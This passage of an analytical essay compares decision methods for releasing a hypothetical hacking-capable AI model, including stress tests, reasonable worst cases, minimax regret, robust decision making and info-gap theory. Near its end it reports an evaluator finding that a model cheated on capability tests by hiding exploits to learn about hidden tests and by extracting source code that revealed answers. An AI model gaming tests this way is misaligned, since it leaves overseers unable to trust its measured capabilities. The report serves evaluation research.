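The 10% minimum makes the imagined downturn steeper when the economy is doing well. If unemployment starts at 4.5%, it has to rise 5.5 points to reach 10%, while from 8% the typical rise of 4 points already takes it past the minimum. The Federal Reserve wants this because risks build up in banks during long expansions, when good conditions also make them hard to see. Likewise, a year without serious attacks is a poor reason to soften the adverse case for the hacking model, and a fixed minimum would stop the developer from doing so.

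The numbers in the rule come from a small historical record. The United States has had five severe recessions in the last half-century, and unemployment rose by 3 to 5 percentage points in all of them except the pandemic recession. The guide assumes that the ratio of house prices to income falls by at least 25%, which is the average of only three national housing downturns and is pulled up by the fall of more than 40% around the 2007–2009 crisis. The central bank therefore also looked at regional downturns in Texas in the 1980s and in New England and California in the early 1990s. Price-to-income ratios fell steeply in all three regions, and banking crises followed.

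The developer could borrow evidence in the same way, from attacks that didn't involve AI. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, so an adverse case in which one hospital closes for a day is too mild. But WannaCry sets only a minimum, because the new model might make such attacks more frequent or let people carry them out who couldn't before, and no past attack shows how large either effect would be. The Federal Reserve can copy the severity of an earlier recession because it is testing banks against another recession, but the developer has no comparable earlier release to copy.

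Two features of the rule would apply to AI deployments even without its numbers. The central bank writes the scenario for all the banks, whereas an AI developer usually writes its own. The central bank also publishes the rule before anyone knows the results, which makes it harder to adjust the severity until a favoured bank passes. However, a bank that knows the recession in advance can arrange its business to survive that recession and neglect others, and the proposal would make the scenarios more predictable. An AI developer could likewise train its filters against the attacks named in a published adverse case.

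### What "reasonable" rules out

The British government uses a verbal standard to choose its adverse cases. Its National Risk Register lists the most serious threats to the country, from floods to terrorism, and describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the "worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, and the government puts the likelihood of this over five years at between 5% and 25%. In the river flooding scenario, a flood in a large urban area lasts two weeks, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks.

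The wording has changed over the years. In 2015 the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* excluded "highly implausible" scenarios, while the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) excluded "highly unlikely" ones. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) discounts "extreme or implausible" variations. Internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) specifies a "challenging yet plausible" case based on appropriate background information. These phrases aren't equivalent. A scenario is implausible if its mechanism makes little sense, but a sensible mechanism can still be unlikely to operate in the next five years. An official who excludes highly unlikely scenarios, rather than only implausible ones, might therefore drop a rare but well-understood catastrophe from the register.

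None of these phrases contains a number. The register's likelihood scale has five bands, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, so officials evidently include some scenarios with a chance below 0.2%. But they don't publish a probability below which a case is too unlikely to be reasonable.

This leaves a lot open. With the hacking model, for example, suppose the developer's staff agree on three bad outcomes of general release, measured in the same units of harm as before.

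| Possible adverse case | Chance within two years | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A gang gets past the filters and shuts down one hospital group | 20% | 10 units |
| The gang sells access, and three hospital groups go down in the same month | 3% | 40 units |
| A self-spreading attack reaches hospitals across the country before the patch does | 0.3% | 400 units |

Someone who thinks a reasonable worst case should have at least a 5% chance would pick the first row. Someone with a 1% cut-off would pick the second, and someone with a 0.1% cut-off would pick the third, which is forty times as harmful as the first. All three could claim to be following the British definition. Expected harm doesn't settle the choice either, because chance times harm is 2 units for the first row and 1.2 for each of the others, so none is negligible. Excluding the third row as a "highly unlikely extreme" would remove more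 than a quarter of the expected harm in the table.

The period over which a risk is assessed also matters. The British government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years, but malicious acts such as cyber attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. Each period is sensible for its kind of risk, but using both makes the risks hard to compare on a single chart. If a flood and a cyber attack each have a 2% chance a year, the flood has a 9.6% chance over five years and the attack about 4% over two, so the flood is placed in a higher likelihood band.

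A new AI model has no obvious place in this system. The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure rather than a sudden event, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. Officials responsible for sudden risks must also show how AI could make them worse, so the hacking model would presumably come in through the entries on cyber attacks. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes one such entry, a worst case in which an attack makes the electricity transmission system fail completely and everyone without a backup generator loses power at once. This scenario could help an official plan for generators, but it would be much less useful to a developer, who needs to know how the likelihood of such a failure would differ between limited and general release.

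The reasonable worst case is mainly a planning tool. A health service preparing for staff absences can plan for half the population falling ill without knowing the exact odds, and much of the preparation will also help in a milder epidemic. But planning for a single case can focus attention on the wrong threat. Britain's main pandemic plan before 2020 was for influenza, but the pandemic that year was caused by a coronavirus. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the government's method, recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty actively. For the release decision, this would mean writing several adverse cases that differ in kind, such as a stolen model, a broken filter and a failure of vetting, and testing every option against each.

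### Missing information in environmental law

Choosing an adverse case is harder when an agency doesn't know enough to describe the worst one. A 1978 American environmental regulation, which the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (1986) reprinted when replacing it, covered this situation. An agency that lacked information about serious harm had to say so. If the information was essential to choosing between the alternatives, the agency had to get it, unless the cost was "exorbitant". If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how likely the worst case was.

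Agencies and companies asked the council to change the rule. In 1983 it suggested a minimum probability below which an agency wouldn't have to do the analysis. Opponents argued, with good reason, that this would make the rule ineffective. An agency that lacks information about a harm often can't tell how probable it is without doing the research that the threshold would let it skip.

The council dropped the worst-case requirement in 1986. Under the new regulation, agencies still had to disclose missing information and obtain it if they could afford to. If they could not obtain it, they had to explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the harm using generally accepted scientific methods. The regulation still covered unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on "pure conjecture" and stayed within the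 "rule of reason". In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a case about a proposed ski resort, that the environmental statute itself did not require a worst-case analysis.

The 1978 regulation would have pushed the developer of the hacking model to find out more before releasing it. The developer could run more tests, ask hospitals how quickly they patch, or use a limited release to gather evidence. This is probably the most useful part of the old rule, although a limited release to vetted users would reveal little about how criminals behave. The worst-case analysis itself would be less useful, because one can imagine almost any option leading to a national disaster. If general release, limited release and holding back all have that same worst case, the analysis doesn't help anyone choose between them.

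The 1986 standard has the opposite weakness, because it could exclude the harm that worries people most. The developer has little evidence on how many criminals would use the model to attack hospitals, so a strict reader could dismiss the whole chain from capability to harm as conjecture. It seems better to ask for evidence on each link and to state which links have none. But the regulation didn't specify how much evidence makes a catastrophe credible, and the British definition is similarly unclear about what makes a worst case reasonable.

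Neither version is in force today. The Council on Environmental Quality removed all its regulations under the statute in an interim rule in February 2025 and confirmed the removal, without changes, in January 2026 (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). The council concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies after Donald Trump revoked the 1977 order by Jimmy Carter that had directed it to issue binding regulations. The statute still requires environmental statements, but agencies now write their own procedures, so they may treat an unlikely catastrophe differently.

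### Starting from failure

All these methods start with a bad event and work out how much damage it does. In a reverse stress test, the assessor instead defines failure first and then looks for combinations of events that would cause it. British bank supervisors began to require such tests after the 2008 financial crisis, partly because banks had been choosing scenarios they already knew they could survive.

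For the hacking model, suppose the developer decides that general release will have failed if it causes 24 units of marginal harm in the first year. The central forecast was 4 units, or 1 unit a month for the four months before an equivalent open model arrives. The developer can now work backwards through the same formula:

harm per month × months before an equivalent arrives = 24

Failure requires 2 units of harm a month if no equivalent open model arrives all year, 3 if one arrives after eight months, and 6 if one arrives after four months, as expected. The first case is a little surprising, because a late rival sounds like good news. A developer that considered only increasingly harmful attacks might never have written an adverse case in which attacks are just twice as harmful as expected and the open model is late.

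The sixfold rise is also easier to reach than it looks, because no single factor has to be extreme. Monthly harm is the number of attackers who get past the filters, multiplied by the break-ins per attacker and the damage per break-in. If each of these is about 82% higher than expected, the total is about six times as high (1.82 × 1.82 × 1.82 ≈ 6).

How likely that is depends on whether the three go wrong together. If each has a 10% chance of being that much higher and they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. If a common cause drives them, it could be close to one in ten. For example, a gang might defeat the filters and sell access to experienced extortionists while a flaw in hospital software remains unpatched. The reverse test finds routes to failure but not their probabilities, and it misses any route that the formula leaves out, such as theft of the weights.

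The test also needs a definition of failure, which is easier to agree on for banks than for AI deployments. A bank has failed when its capital has run out or nobody will lend to it. For the hacking model, a hospital director might set the threshold for failure at 5 units, and a software maintainer who values the repairs might set it at 50. People who disagree about the threshold can at least do so openly, before they see which option passes.

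### Checking scenarios against a distribution

An assessor who has written several scenarios may still have missed an important risk or covered the same one twice. Adrian and colleagues developed scenario synthesis partly to detect these problems. The method requires each scenario to be expressed as a probability distribution, because the outcome remains uncertain even if the scenario's assumptions hold. It also requires a reference distribution, which describes the overall risks without assuming any particular scenario.

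With three scenarios, the method mixes their distributions:

mixture = a × distribution A + b × distribution B + c × distribution C

The weights a, b and c can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer searches for the weights that bring the mixture closest to the reference. If even the best mixture leaves part of the reference uncovered, the set of scenarios has a gap. If two scenarios have nearly the same distribution, one of them adds little to the set.

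Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, tried this at the Bank of England on Scenarios A, B and C, which the Bank had published in April without a central forecast. Their reference was a survey in which British firms give probabilities for inflation a year ahead. The best mixture put nearly two thirds of the weight on B, one third on C and almost none on A. It covered 99% of the inflation risks in the segments of the reference that they examined, meaning that an outcome drawn from one of those segments would look consistent with the mixture 99 times out of 100. Without C, the scenario with the worst inflation, coverage fell to between 87% and 89%.

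This is good evidence that Scenario C belonged in the set, but the evidence for A is weaker. Brignone and colleagues conclude that all three scenarios are needed, but A had almost no weight here, so it added almost nothing to the mixture, and they don't report the coverage without it. They also tested other reference distributions, where A may have mattered more.

The 99% is also weaker evidence about extreme events, because the segments run only from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the reference and so exclude the worst tenth of inflation outcomes. The survey data provide little information about that tenth. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through five percentiles, the highest of which was the 90th, so the probabilities beyond it depend on the shape of the curve. An adverse case meant for a one-in-a-hundred disaster could therefore be far too mild without affecting the reported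 coverage.

The weights depend on the reference, and they are not the Bank's probabilities for the scenarios. In a second exercise, the researchers took the interest rate paths that a model recommended for each scenario and compared them with a distribution derived from option prices. A and B together now received three fifths of the weight and C two fifths. Leaving out C had a much larger effect here, reducing coverage in the upper half of the distribution, up to the 90th percentile, from 94% to 41%. This exercise changed the quantity being compared as well as the reference, so it can't show how much the reference alone matters. The researchers accept that policymakers may hold a different view of the overall risks, and may weight the scenarios differently for reasons the statistics leave out.

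### A reference for harm from a frontier model

The Bank had two respectable references to choose from, because firms see prices change every month and traders lose money if they misjudge interest rates. Nobody has a similar reference for the harm caused by releasing a frontier model. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed rougher assessments of AI risk that federal agencies had prepared for different sectors of the economy. None measured both the size of a harm and its likelihood, which a distribution requires.

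Expert surveys about AI as a whole are a poor substitute for an estimate of the difference that one release makes, which is what the developer needs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming business as usual. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, which are very different events. The probabilities also can't simply be added up. If each of the 18 areas had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the areas were independent, but only 10% if the experts had the same catastrophe in mind each time.

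The developer could ask its own experts for a distribution, but then the weights would mostly reflect whom it asked. Take the chief scientist and the regulator, who disagree about the chance of a disaster. Suppose the developer writes two scenarios for general release: a quiet year with no chance of a disaster and a bad year with a 50% chance. The weight on the bad year that reproduces a person's view is:

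weight on the bad year = that person's probability of a disaster / 50%

For the same scenarios, the chief scientist's 5% gives the bad year a weight of 10%, and the regulator's 40% gives it 80%. If the developer published only the first weight, readers could easily mistake the chief scientist's opinion for a statistical result.

The check for gaps is more useful because it doesn't require anyone to agree on a reference. Suppose the bad year had only a 30% chance of a disaster. Some mixture would still match the chief scientist's view, but even putting all the weight on the bad year would not reach the regulator's 40%. The regulator would have no reason to accept the test until the developer wrote a worse adverse case.

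## Choosing when probabilities are not agreed

The chief scientist and the regulator may never agree on how likely a disaster is, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the hacking model. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, some of which need no probabilities. Suppose an assessor has valued each option in three scenarios. The figures are invented and give the net value to society over one year, in billions of dollars.

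| | Mild | Central | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 10 | 5 | −60 |
| Limited release | 5 | 4 | −8 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The gains come from flaws that defenders repair, and the losses come from attacks. Criminals gain almost nothing from the model in the mild scenario and a little in the central one. In the severe scenario, a gang gets access to the model before hospitals have patched their systems. Under general release, the gang breaks the filters within weeks, and under limited release, it pays a vetted user for access. If the developer holds the model back, the gang has to steal a copy, which takes most of the year. The figures are outcomes rather than differences from a counterfactual, so holding the model back can also lose money.

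### One table, three choices

An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers agree on dropping dominated options. This would rule out a limited release with looser vetting, worth 5, 4 and −12. But none of the three options in the table is dominated, and Dominitz and Manski see no single best rule for choosing among undominated options, only reasonable ones.

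A developer that looked only at the central scenario would choose general release, which is worth 5, over limited release, which is worth 4. It would risk a loss of 60 to gain an extra 1.

The maximin rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, compares options only by their worst outcomes. These are −60, −8 and −2, so a developer who follows maximin holds the model back.

The third rule uses regret, which is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. In the severe scenario, holding back is the best option, at −2, so general release has a regret of 58. Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

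| Regret | Mild | Central | Severe | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 0 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Limited release | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Holding back | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

This time the answer is limited release. It is at most 6 behind the best option in each of the three scenarios, though it isn't the best in any of them.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. The difference is clearest when a scenario is terrible whatever the developer does. If we add a fourth scenario, identical to the central one except that a rival's model causes $100 billion of damage, the three options are worth −95, −96 and −100 in it, and general release has the best worst outcome. A developer who follows maximin would switch from the most cautious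 option to the least cautious because of a disaster it can't affect. The regrets in the new scenario are only 0, 1 and 5, so minimax regret still favours limited release.

Planners of energy systems and other infrastructure often use minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", because nobody can put good probabilities on what will happen over the next few decades. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) offers a second reason, that regret gives weight to the scenarios where the decision makes a significant difference. The paper assumes that the decision doesn't change the scenarios. That is reasonable when the decision is about a power station and the scenarios are about the weather, but less so for an AI release, which may lead a rival to release its model sooner.

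### How likely the severe case has to be

Another approach is to leave the probability blank and calculate where the best option changes. Let p be the probability of the severe scenario, and split the remaining probability equally between mild and central. The expected values are:

general release = 7.5 × (1 − p) − 60p

limited release = 4.5 × (1 − p) − 8p

holding back = −2p

General release beats limited release if 3 × (1 − p) is greater than 52p, which means p is below 3/55, or about 5.5%. Limited release beats holding back if 4.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 6p, which means p is below about 43%. Limited release is best between these two break-even probabilities, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the severe scenario has a 10% or a 35% chance.

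The equal split is an assumption, and it affects the lower boundary more than the upper one. If all the remaining probability goes to the mild scenario, the lower boundary rises from 5.5% to 8.8%. If it all goes to the central scenario, the lower boundary falls to 1.9%. The upper boundary stays between 40% and 45%. The size of the loss also matters, because if general release lost 30 in the severe scenario instead of 60, it would beat limited release until the probability of that scenario reached 12%.

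### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed, is a way to improve the fixed list of options from which the developer has chosen so far. The analyst starts from an option and looks for the conditions in which it would fail. Analysts usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the best option under it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that under deep uncertainty the usual approach ends either in gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or in overconfident plans that fail when the future differs from the forecast.

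The analyst begins by listing the options, the uncertainties and the relationship between them. Take limited release, and suppose that three things are uncertain: how many vetted accounts leak to criminals (none to four), how many weeks hospitals take to patch (4, 6, 8, 10 or 12) and how much the defenders' repairs are worth ($4, $5, $6 or $7 billion). Each leaked account causes $0.25 billion of damage for every week before the patch:

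value = repairs − 0.25 × leaked accounts × weeks to patch

The three earlier scenarios are points in this model. The mild case has repairs worth 5 and no leaks, which gives a value of 5. The central case has repairs worth 5 and one leak, with four weeks to patch, which gives 4. The severe case has repairs worth 4 and four leaks, with twelve weeks to patch, which gives −8.

Next, the analyst runs the model for many futures. This example has only 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations, while a real study might run thousands through a detailed simulation. The analyst must also define failure. If failure means losing money, limited release fails in 28 of the 100 futures.

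In the third step, scenario discovery, the analyst looks for a short description of the failures. In this model, most of them happen when at least three accounts leak and patching takes at least eight weeks. That description fits 24 futures, including 22 of the 28 failures. It leaves out the value of the repairs, so people who disagree about that value can set the argument aside for now. An analyst can find the pattern by eye with three inputs, but needs a search algorithm with thirty.

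The developer then revises the option, for example by giving software vendors the model four weeks before anyone else. This shortens every patching time by four weeks, but the delay for other defenders reduces the value of the repairs by $1 billion. Limited release now fails in 14 futures instead of 28. Its values in the original table change from 5, 4 and −8 to 4, 4 and −5, and it now beats holding back if the probability of the severe scenario is below 57%, compared with 43% before. The analyst can repeat the process on the revised option, which will fail in other ways.

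The 28 failures in 100 futures don't amount to a 28% chance of failure, because the share would have been higher if the analyst had included more futures with slow patching. Some philosophers therefore suspect that robust decision making depends on the probabilities it is meant to do without, since counting futures treats them as equally likely. This is a fair objection to ranking options by the share of futures in which they succeed, but a much weaker one to the description of the failures. If the analyst's model is right, three leaks and eight weeks of patching will usually cause a loss, however likely anyone thinks that combination is. The parties can then discuss whether it could happen, which is a narrower question than how dangerous the AI model is.

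"If the model is right" is a big assumption. For example, each leaked account might do more damage than the last because the gangs share what they learn. Running the model more times would not reveal this effect if its formula leaves it out.

### Plans that change at a trigger

The developer can also decide now what would make it change course later. Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues, who worked on Dutch water management, published the best-known version of this approach in 2013 as "dynamic adaptive policy pathways". The planner draws each option as a route and marks the point where it would stop meeting its objective, along with the routes still open from there. London's Thames flood plan works similarly. Engineers maintain and raise the existing defences, and can decide on a new barrier sooner or later depending on how fast the sea rises.

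A trigger has to come before the point of failure, because changing course takes time. Suppose hospitals patch in eight weeks and the repairs are worth only $4 billion. Two leaked accounts would cancel the benefit of limited release, and a third would make it a loss. If the developer takes a few weeks to notice a leak and close the account, it should probably act on the first confirmed leak. If patching slows to twelve weeks, two leaks would be enough to cause a loss, so the developer has to monitor both patching times and accounts.

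The order of the options also matters, because some forms of deployment are harder to undo than others. Planning by pathways therefore favours starting with options that keep others open, such as holding back or limited release, even without counting the value of what the developer learns along the way.

Mengesha treats the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies as triggers of this kind. For example, a model that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical level needs stronger safeguards. He objects that these triggers are mostly internal and that developers set them separately for each type of hazard. A hacking test can show that a model has become more capable, but not that hospitals have fallen behind with patching. He wants developers to add signposts from the outside world. He also notes a trigger in Anthropic's proposals that is adaptive but relaxes a commitment, since it allows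 lower safeguards if another company passes a threshold without them.

Badly set triggers can raise false alarms, which make people take the next alarm less seriously and lead to pressure for weaker standards, or miss signals, which lets harm build up unnoticed. Speed is a more basic problem. Engineers planning for sea-level rise have decades of warning, but a self-spreading attack could reach hospitals across a country within a day. Triggers can handle slow changes, such as those in leaked accounts and patching times, but against a sudden attack the developer has only the precautions it took beforehand.

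### Info-gap theory and its critics

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, which he set out in a 2001 book, starts from the best available estimate and measures how wrong it could be before an option becomes unacceptable:

robustness = the largest error at which the option still meets the requirement

In the payoff table, general release produces repairs worth 10, and the central estimate of the damage from attacks is 5. For limited release, the repairs are worth 5 and the central estimate of the damage is 1. Suppose the developer will accept a loss of at most 2. Limited release is more robust because it meets this requirement until the damage is 7 times the estimate (5 − 7 = −2), while general release meets it only until the damage is 2.4 times the estimate (10 − 12 = −2).

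The ranking depends on the gain the developer requires. If the target is at least 4, general release still meets it with damage up to 1.2 times the estimate, while limited release has no margin. An ambitious target can therefore make the riskier option look safer.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for years and once called it "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that the calculation starts from an estimate and works outwards, although under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be badly wrong. In the running example, the severe scenario involves damage of 70 under general release and 13 under limited release, which are 14 and 13 times the estimates. Both are far beyond the margins of 2.4 and 7, so neither option passes in that scenario, and the calculation doesn't show which one fails worse. Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is only a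 form of maximin, applied to the neighbourhood of an estimate.

Ben-Haim replies that info-gap has no fixed worst case, because the range of possible errors can grow without limit, and that it looks for an acceptable result, not the best one. Defenders of the method add that the estimate is the best available, so people should know how wrong it can be before the result becomes unacceptable. This is a good argument for using info-gap as a sensitivity test. But the developer's estimate of misuse comes from weaker models, so it could be wrong by a factor of ten. If it is, a decision based on values near the estimate seems hard to defend.

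### What the regret result depends on

Minimax regret doesn't start from a single estimate, but it gives whoever writes the scenarios great power over the result. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) proves that two "extreme" scenarios essentially determine the result if the cost functions are convex, which roughly means that costs rise faster the further a decision is from the ideal one. The other scenarios don't matter unless they become more extreme than those two.

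The theorem best suits choices of amount, such as how much to invest, but the same thing happens with the three release options. All the maximum regrets come from the mild and severe scenarios, so they would still be 58, 6 and 10 if the assessor deleted the central scenario. The central scenario therefore has no influence on the choice, even though it probably took the most work. The two extremes have a lot of influence. If limited release lost 13 in the severe scenario instead of 8, its maximum regret would be 11, and the developer would hold back. If the assessor left out the severe scenario, the developer would choose general release.

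The choice also depends on which options are listed, which is harder to defend. Suppose that a regulator bans general release, which the developer wasn't going to choose anyway. The best value in the mild scenario is now 5 instead of 10, so the maximum regret of holding back falls from 10 to 5. The maximum regret of limited release is still 6. The developer would therefore switch from limited release to holding back, although nothing about either option has changed. The developer wouldn't switch with the improved version of limited release, in which vendors get the model first, because that version has a maximum regret of 3, compared with 4 for holding back.

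The list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory requires a list of possible states in advance, so it covers only "known unknowns". *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) partly addresses this by adding a "residual state" for everything the list leaves out. The analyst gives this state a weight and states the most by which each option could beat the other in it. Suppose general release is banned, limited release is in its original version, and the residual state has half the weight of a listed scenario. Limited release then wins again if it could beat holding back by at least 12 in some unlisted scenario, because half of 12 equals limited release's existing regret of 6. For example, a rival's model might cause a wave of attacks that only well-prepared defenders could stop. But holding back still wins if it could beat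 limited release by even more in another unlisted scenario. The calculation requires a guess about events that nobody has described, but it shows how large the omission would have to be to change the choice.

One can reasonably reply to these objections that every method depends on somebody's choice of assumptions, and that minimax regret at least shows which numbers decide the result. A reader of the table can see that the choice depends on what limited release would lose in the severe scenario, and can ask for better evidence on that figure. This reply doesn't answer the objection about the banned option, so an assessor who uses minimax regret should check whether the result changes when the losing options are removed from the list.

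### Does every choice imply a probability?

Another complaint about maximin is that it ignores likelihood. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a planner who knows how well people do under the present policy and which people prefer a new one, but not how much better or worse off the new one would make them. The worst possible result of the new policy is always below the present level, so a planner who follows maximin keeps the present policy even if 99% of people want the change.

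Minimax regret does better in that case because the votes can alter the choice, but it also ignores likelihood. The maximum regrets for the hacking model would be the same even if the severe scenario had a one-in-a-million chance. Supporters of the rule can reply that it applies only to plausible scenarios, but deciding which scenarios are plausible requires a judgment about likelihood.

Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, go further and argue that nobody can really choose without probabilities. In the payoff table, with the equal split, a developer who holds the model back acts as if the severe scenario had a chance of at least 43%. One who chooses limited release acts as if the chance were between 5.5% and 43%. The argument draws on a theorem that goes back to Wald. With a finite list of scenarios, any option that no other option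 or mixture of options dominates is the best choice for some set of probabilities. In the voting problem, the planner who follows minimax regret makes the same choice as a Bayesian who expects the new policy's effect to be at the midpoint of its possible range. Bayesians therefore favour stating the probabilities openly so that people can criticise them.

Much of this is right, and it gives a useful way to check a decision against a stated probability. A chief executive who puts the chance of the severe scenario at 10% but still holds the model back is either inconsistent or counting something the table leaves out. But a choice implies only a range of probabilities, and for limited release that range is wide. People can agree on the choice without any of them settling on a particular probability within the range.

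Some Bayesians would respond to ignorance by giving each scenario the same probability. With three scenarios, this favours limited release, which averages +0.3, against −0.7 for holding back and −15 for general release. But suppose the assessor splits the severe scenario into two, one with a stolen password and one with a bribed employee, and gives both the same values. Severe scenarios now have half the total probability, and holding back has the highest average. Equal probabilities are therefore not neutral, because they depend on how finely the assessor divides the scenarios. Minimax regret isn't affected by such duplicates.

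Break-even probabilities help most when the members of a group hold different probabilities. Suppose the disaster on which the chief scientist and the regulator disagree is the severe scenario. The expected values under their two probabilities are:

| | Chief scientist (5%) | Regulator (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 4.1 | −19.5 |
| Limited release | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Holding back | −0.1 | −0.8 |

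The chief scientist narrowly prefers general release because their estimate of 5% is just below the break-even probability of 5.5%. The regulator prefers limited release. By the chief scientist's figures, limited release would cost only $0.25 billion more than general release, while by the regulator's figures, general release would cost $19 billion more than limited release. They can therefore agree on limited release without agreeing on the probability. A Bayesian can accept every step of this calculation.

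A break-even probability can narrow a dispute about likelihood, but the parties must also agree on the payoffs, because people who value the outcomes differently will have different break-even points. If a hospital director counts every loss in the severe scenario double, limited release is better than holding back only if the probability of that scenario is below 27%. At the regulator's 40%, the director would want the model held back.

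### What has been tried on AI policy

So far, more people in AI policy have advocated these methods than have used them. Ziosi and colleagues judge the suitability of these methods, including robust decision making, for frontier AI to be "largely untested and highly context-dependent". Some developers' frameworks refer to weighing costs and benefits, but cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify.

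Other recent work mostly argues for trying these methods. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments can't base their controls on a single forecast of technical progress through 2030, and proposes controls that officials revise as evidence changes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends that regulators test rules on simulated societies before adopting them. Neither proposal is evidence that the methods work for AI.

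The nearest thing to a trial is a computer search by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They looked for combinations of policies against three harms from AI in the media, one of which was political manipulation. For that harm, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. Since each measure can be in or out, there are just over two billion possible combinations. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far. A language model rewrote three short stories about each harm as if the policies were in force, and a model matched to ratings by the public scored how severe and widespread the harm still seemed. The search combined these scores with costs and public support:

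score = weight × harm reduced − weight × cost + weight × public support

The search selected only a few cheap and popular measures when the three parts had equal weight, but a large and varied set when the researchers put reducing harm first. The method resembles robust decision making in that it searches widely and shows how the answer changes under different priorities. But it tests each combination against only three stories per harm and doesn't look for the conditions in which a policy fails. As Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, it also measures how harmful the stories seem to readers, not what the policies would do. They set the costs themselves, with only moderate agreement.

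Mengesha's proposal is closer to the original method, though he has not tested it either. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating how they would respond to each scenario and what would trigger that response. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to warn hospitals. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

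Like break-even probabilities, the registry would let people coordinate without agreeing on the odds. Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When players didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, contributions collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. He attributes this to doubt about what the other players would do, which published plans could reduce. But AI companies would have reason to resist, because a published trigger limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. The registry would also depend on its library of scenarios. Mengesha would put an independent panel with rotating members in charge of the library, which would give them much of the power that the assessor has over the payoff table.

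## Measuring a frontier model's capabilities and early effects

Invented payoffs are enough to compare decision rules, but a real developer needs figures based on evidence. It usually starts with a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do under stated conditions. For an impact assessment, the test has to produce a quantity, a range showing how wrong it may be, and some link to events outside the test. For the hacking model, these might be the share of test break-ins that succeed, an interval around that share, and evidence on how many hospitals would lose their systems as a result. Even the best-known measure of AI capability is weak in all three respects.

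### One model, three estimates

That measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models. METR gives a model software tasks of known difficulty, where difficulty means the time a skilled person needs. It then estimates the length of task that the model would complete half the time. An analysis from March by METR (2026) sets out the formula, which is equivalent to:

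chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one in two chance of success. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds four times in five on 3-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, it reaches that rate only on tasks of 45 minutes or less.

In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capabilities depends heavily on how METR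 treats such attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

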